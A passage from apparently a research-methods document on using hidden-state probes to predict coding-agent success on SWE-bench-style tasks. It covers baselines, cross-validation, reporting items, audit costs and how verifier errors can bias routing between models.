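| Difficulty baseline using the issue text and repository | It measures how much of the pooled score requires no hidden states |
| Surface features at turn ten, such as tokens so far, error messages and token probabilities | They are cheap and may carry the same signal |
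| A language model fine-tuned on the issue and the first ten turns | It tests whether the signal is visible in the text |
| Verdicts shuffled within each task | Each task keeps its number of passes, so a within-task AUROC clearly above 0.5 points to a fault in the analysis |
| A second verifier, such as extra tests that the agent never sees | A probe that has learned the gaps in the first test suite should do worse against it |

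NAAIMES suggests keeping 20% to 30% of a benchmark's items for the final evaluation and tuning on most of the rest. Here, holding out a quarter of the tasks would leave only about 33 mixed tasks for the final evaluation, which would double the standard error and raise the smallest detectable AUROC from 0.567 to about 0.63. Nested cross-validation avoids this by using each task once as a test task. The team chooses the layer and other settings using only the training tasks of each split.

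The team should name one layer and one turn as its main test. Reading four layers at four turns makes sixteen tests, and sixteen independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 56% of the time.

The difficulty baseline should be strong, because a probe could otherwise beat it just by picking up how hard the task is. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a predictor by Ge and colleagues that reached an AUROC of 0.841 on unseen SWE-bench Verified tasks using only facts about the task, and 0.786 using only the problem statement.

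The usual test for surface features is whether adding hidden states improves a predictor that already uses those features. Di Cicco instead removed the linear effect of prompt length from each number in the hidden state, and the probe's AUROC fell from 0.881 to 0.842. This method is quick, but it leaves in any nonlinear effect of length, so it supplements the direct comparison rather than replacing it.

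A probe may score lower against the second verifier because that verifier makes more mistakes. To check this, researchers need to read the runs on which the two verifiers disagree. If the probe's predictions match the first verifier's labels on runs where those labels are wrong, the probe has learned that verifier's errors.

### What to report

Gupta and Joshi compiled a reporting protocol for studies that train models on verdicts. Most of it carries over to probing, sometimes with a change:

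| Item for training studies | Equivalent for a probe study |
|---|---|
| The verifier's identity, version, extraction settings and output limit | The same |
| Both error rates, on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training | Both error rates, once for each model, as the model doesn't change |
| Share of invalid responses | The same, broken down by cause |
| A trusted reward next to the training reward | AUROC on audited outcomes next to AUROC on verdicts |
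| Baselines trained on random rewards and on rewards for format | Shuffled verdicts and surface features |
| More than one model family, with results by problem and category | The same |
| Benchmarks newer than the model, and a check for contamination | The same, since a probe might only detect that the model remembers a published fix |
| Audited reference answers, and released verdicts and code | The same, plus the saved tokens or states |

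Their items on training checkpoints and on filtering one model's outputs before training another on them don't apply. Those items, and the advice to attack model judges with inputs designed to fool them, would apply if developers trained a model on the probe's score.

The recommendations of Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues already concern failure prediction, so they apply directly. They ask researchers to report the within-task AUROC, the share of pairs that come from the same task, and the gap between the pooled and within-task scores. In the planned study, about 0.026% of pairs would come from the same task. They also recommend that predictors use only information available at the time of the prediction. If someone proposes to act on the score, for example by stopping runs, they recommend comparing that proposal with a policy that has the same budget but only chooses which tasks to attempt.

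### Costs, and what routing can do without

The 5,000 runs use 180 million tokens at 36,000 tokens each. The audit may well cost more. If each patch takes 15 minutes to review, one reviewer needs 110 hours to check 200 random passes, 200 fails and the 40 suspicious passes, and a second reviewer doubles that. NAAIMES advises starting with small runs to catch faults before spending the full budget, but it does not address what an evaluator with too little money should prioritize.

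For a within-task claim, the team should cut the number of models, layers and turns before it cuts attempts or the audit. A within-task comparison is impossible with only one attempt per task, but the team can still learn something about a model by testing one of its layers. Using existing data can also avoid most of the generation, provided the data include failed attempts, as the public collection that Bulut used does.

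There are fewer requirements when the aim is only routing. One attempt per task is enough, and the team can drop the within-task AUROC, the power calculation for mixed tasks and the states recorded during the run. Di Cicco's study has a design of this kind. The team still needs text-based predictors, now as competitors to the probe, because the probe is unnecessary if a classifier that reads only the issue text routes just as well.

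Routing still requires a frozen verifier, fixed labelling rules, splits by task and an audit, which must cover every model the router can choose. Suppose one model solves 80% of the tasks, but the verifier rejects a tenth of its correct answers because of their formatting, so its measured success rate is 72%. A second model that solves 75% and has no formatting problems will appear better, and a router trained on these verdicts will tend to send tasks to the weaker model.
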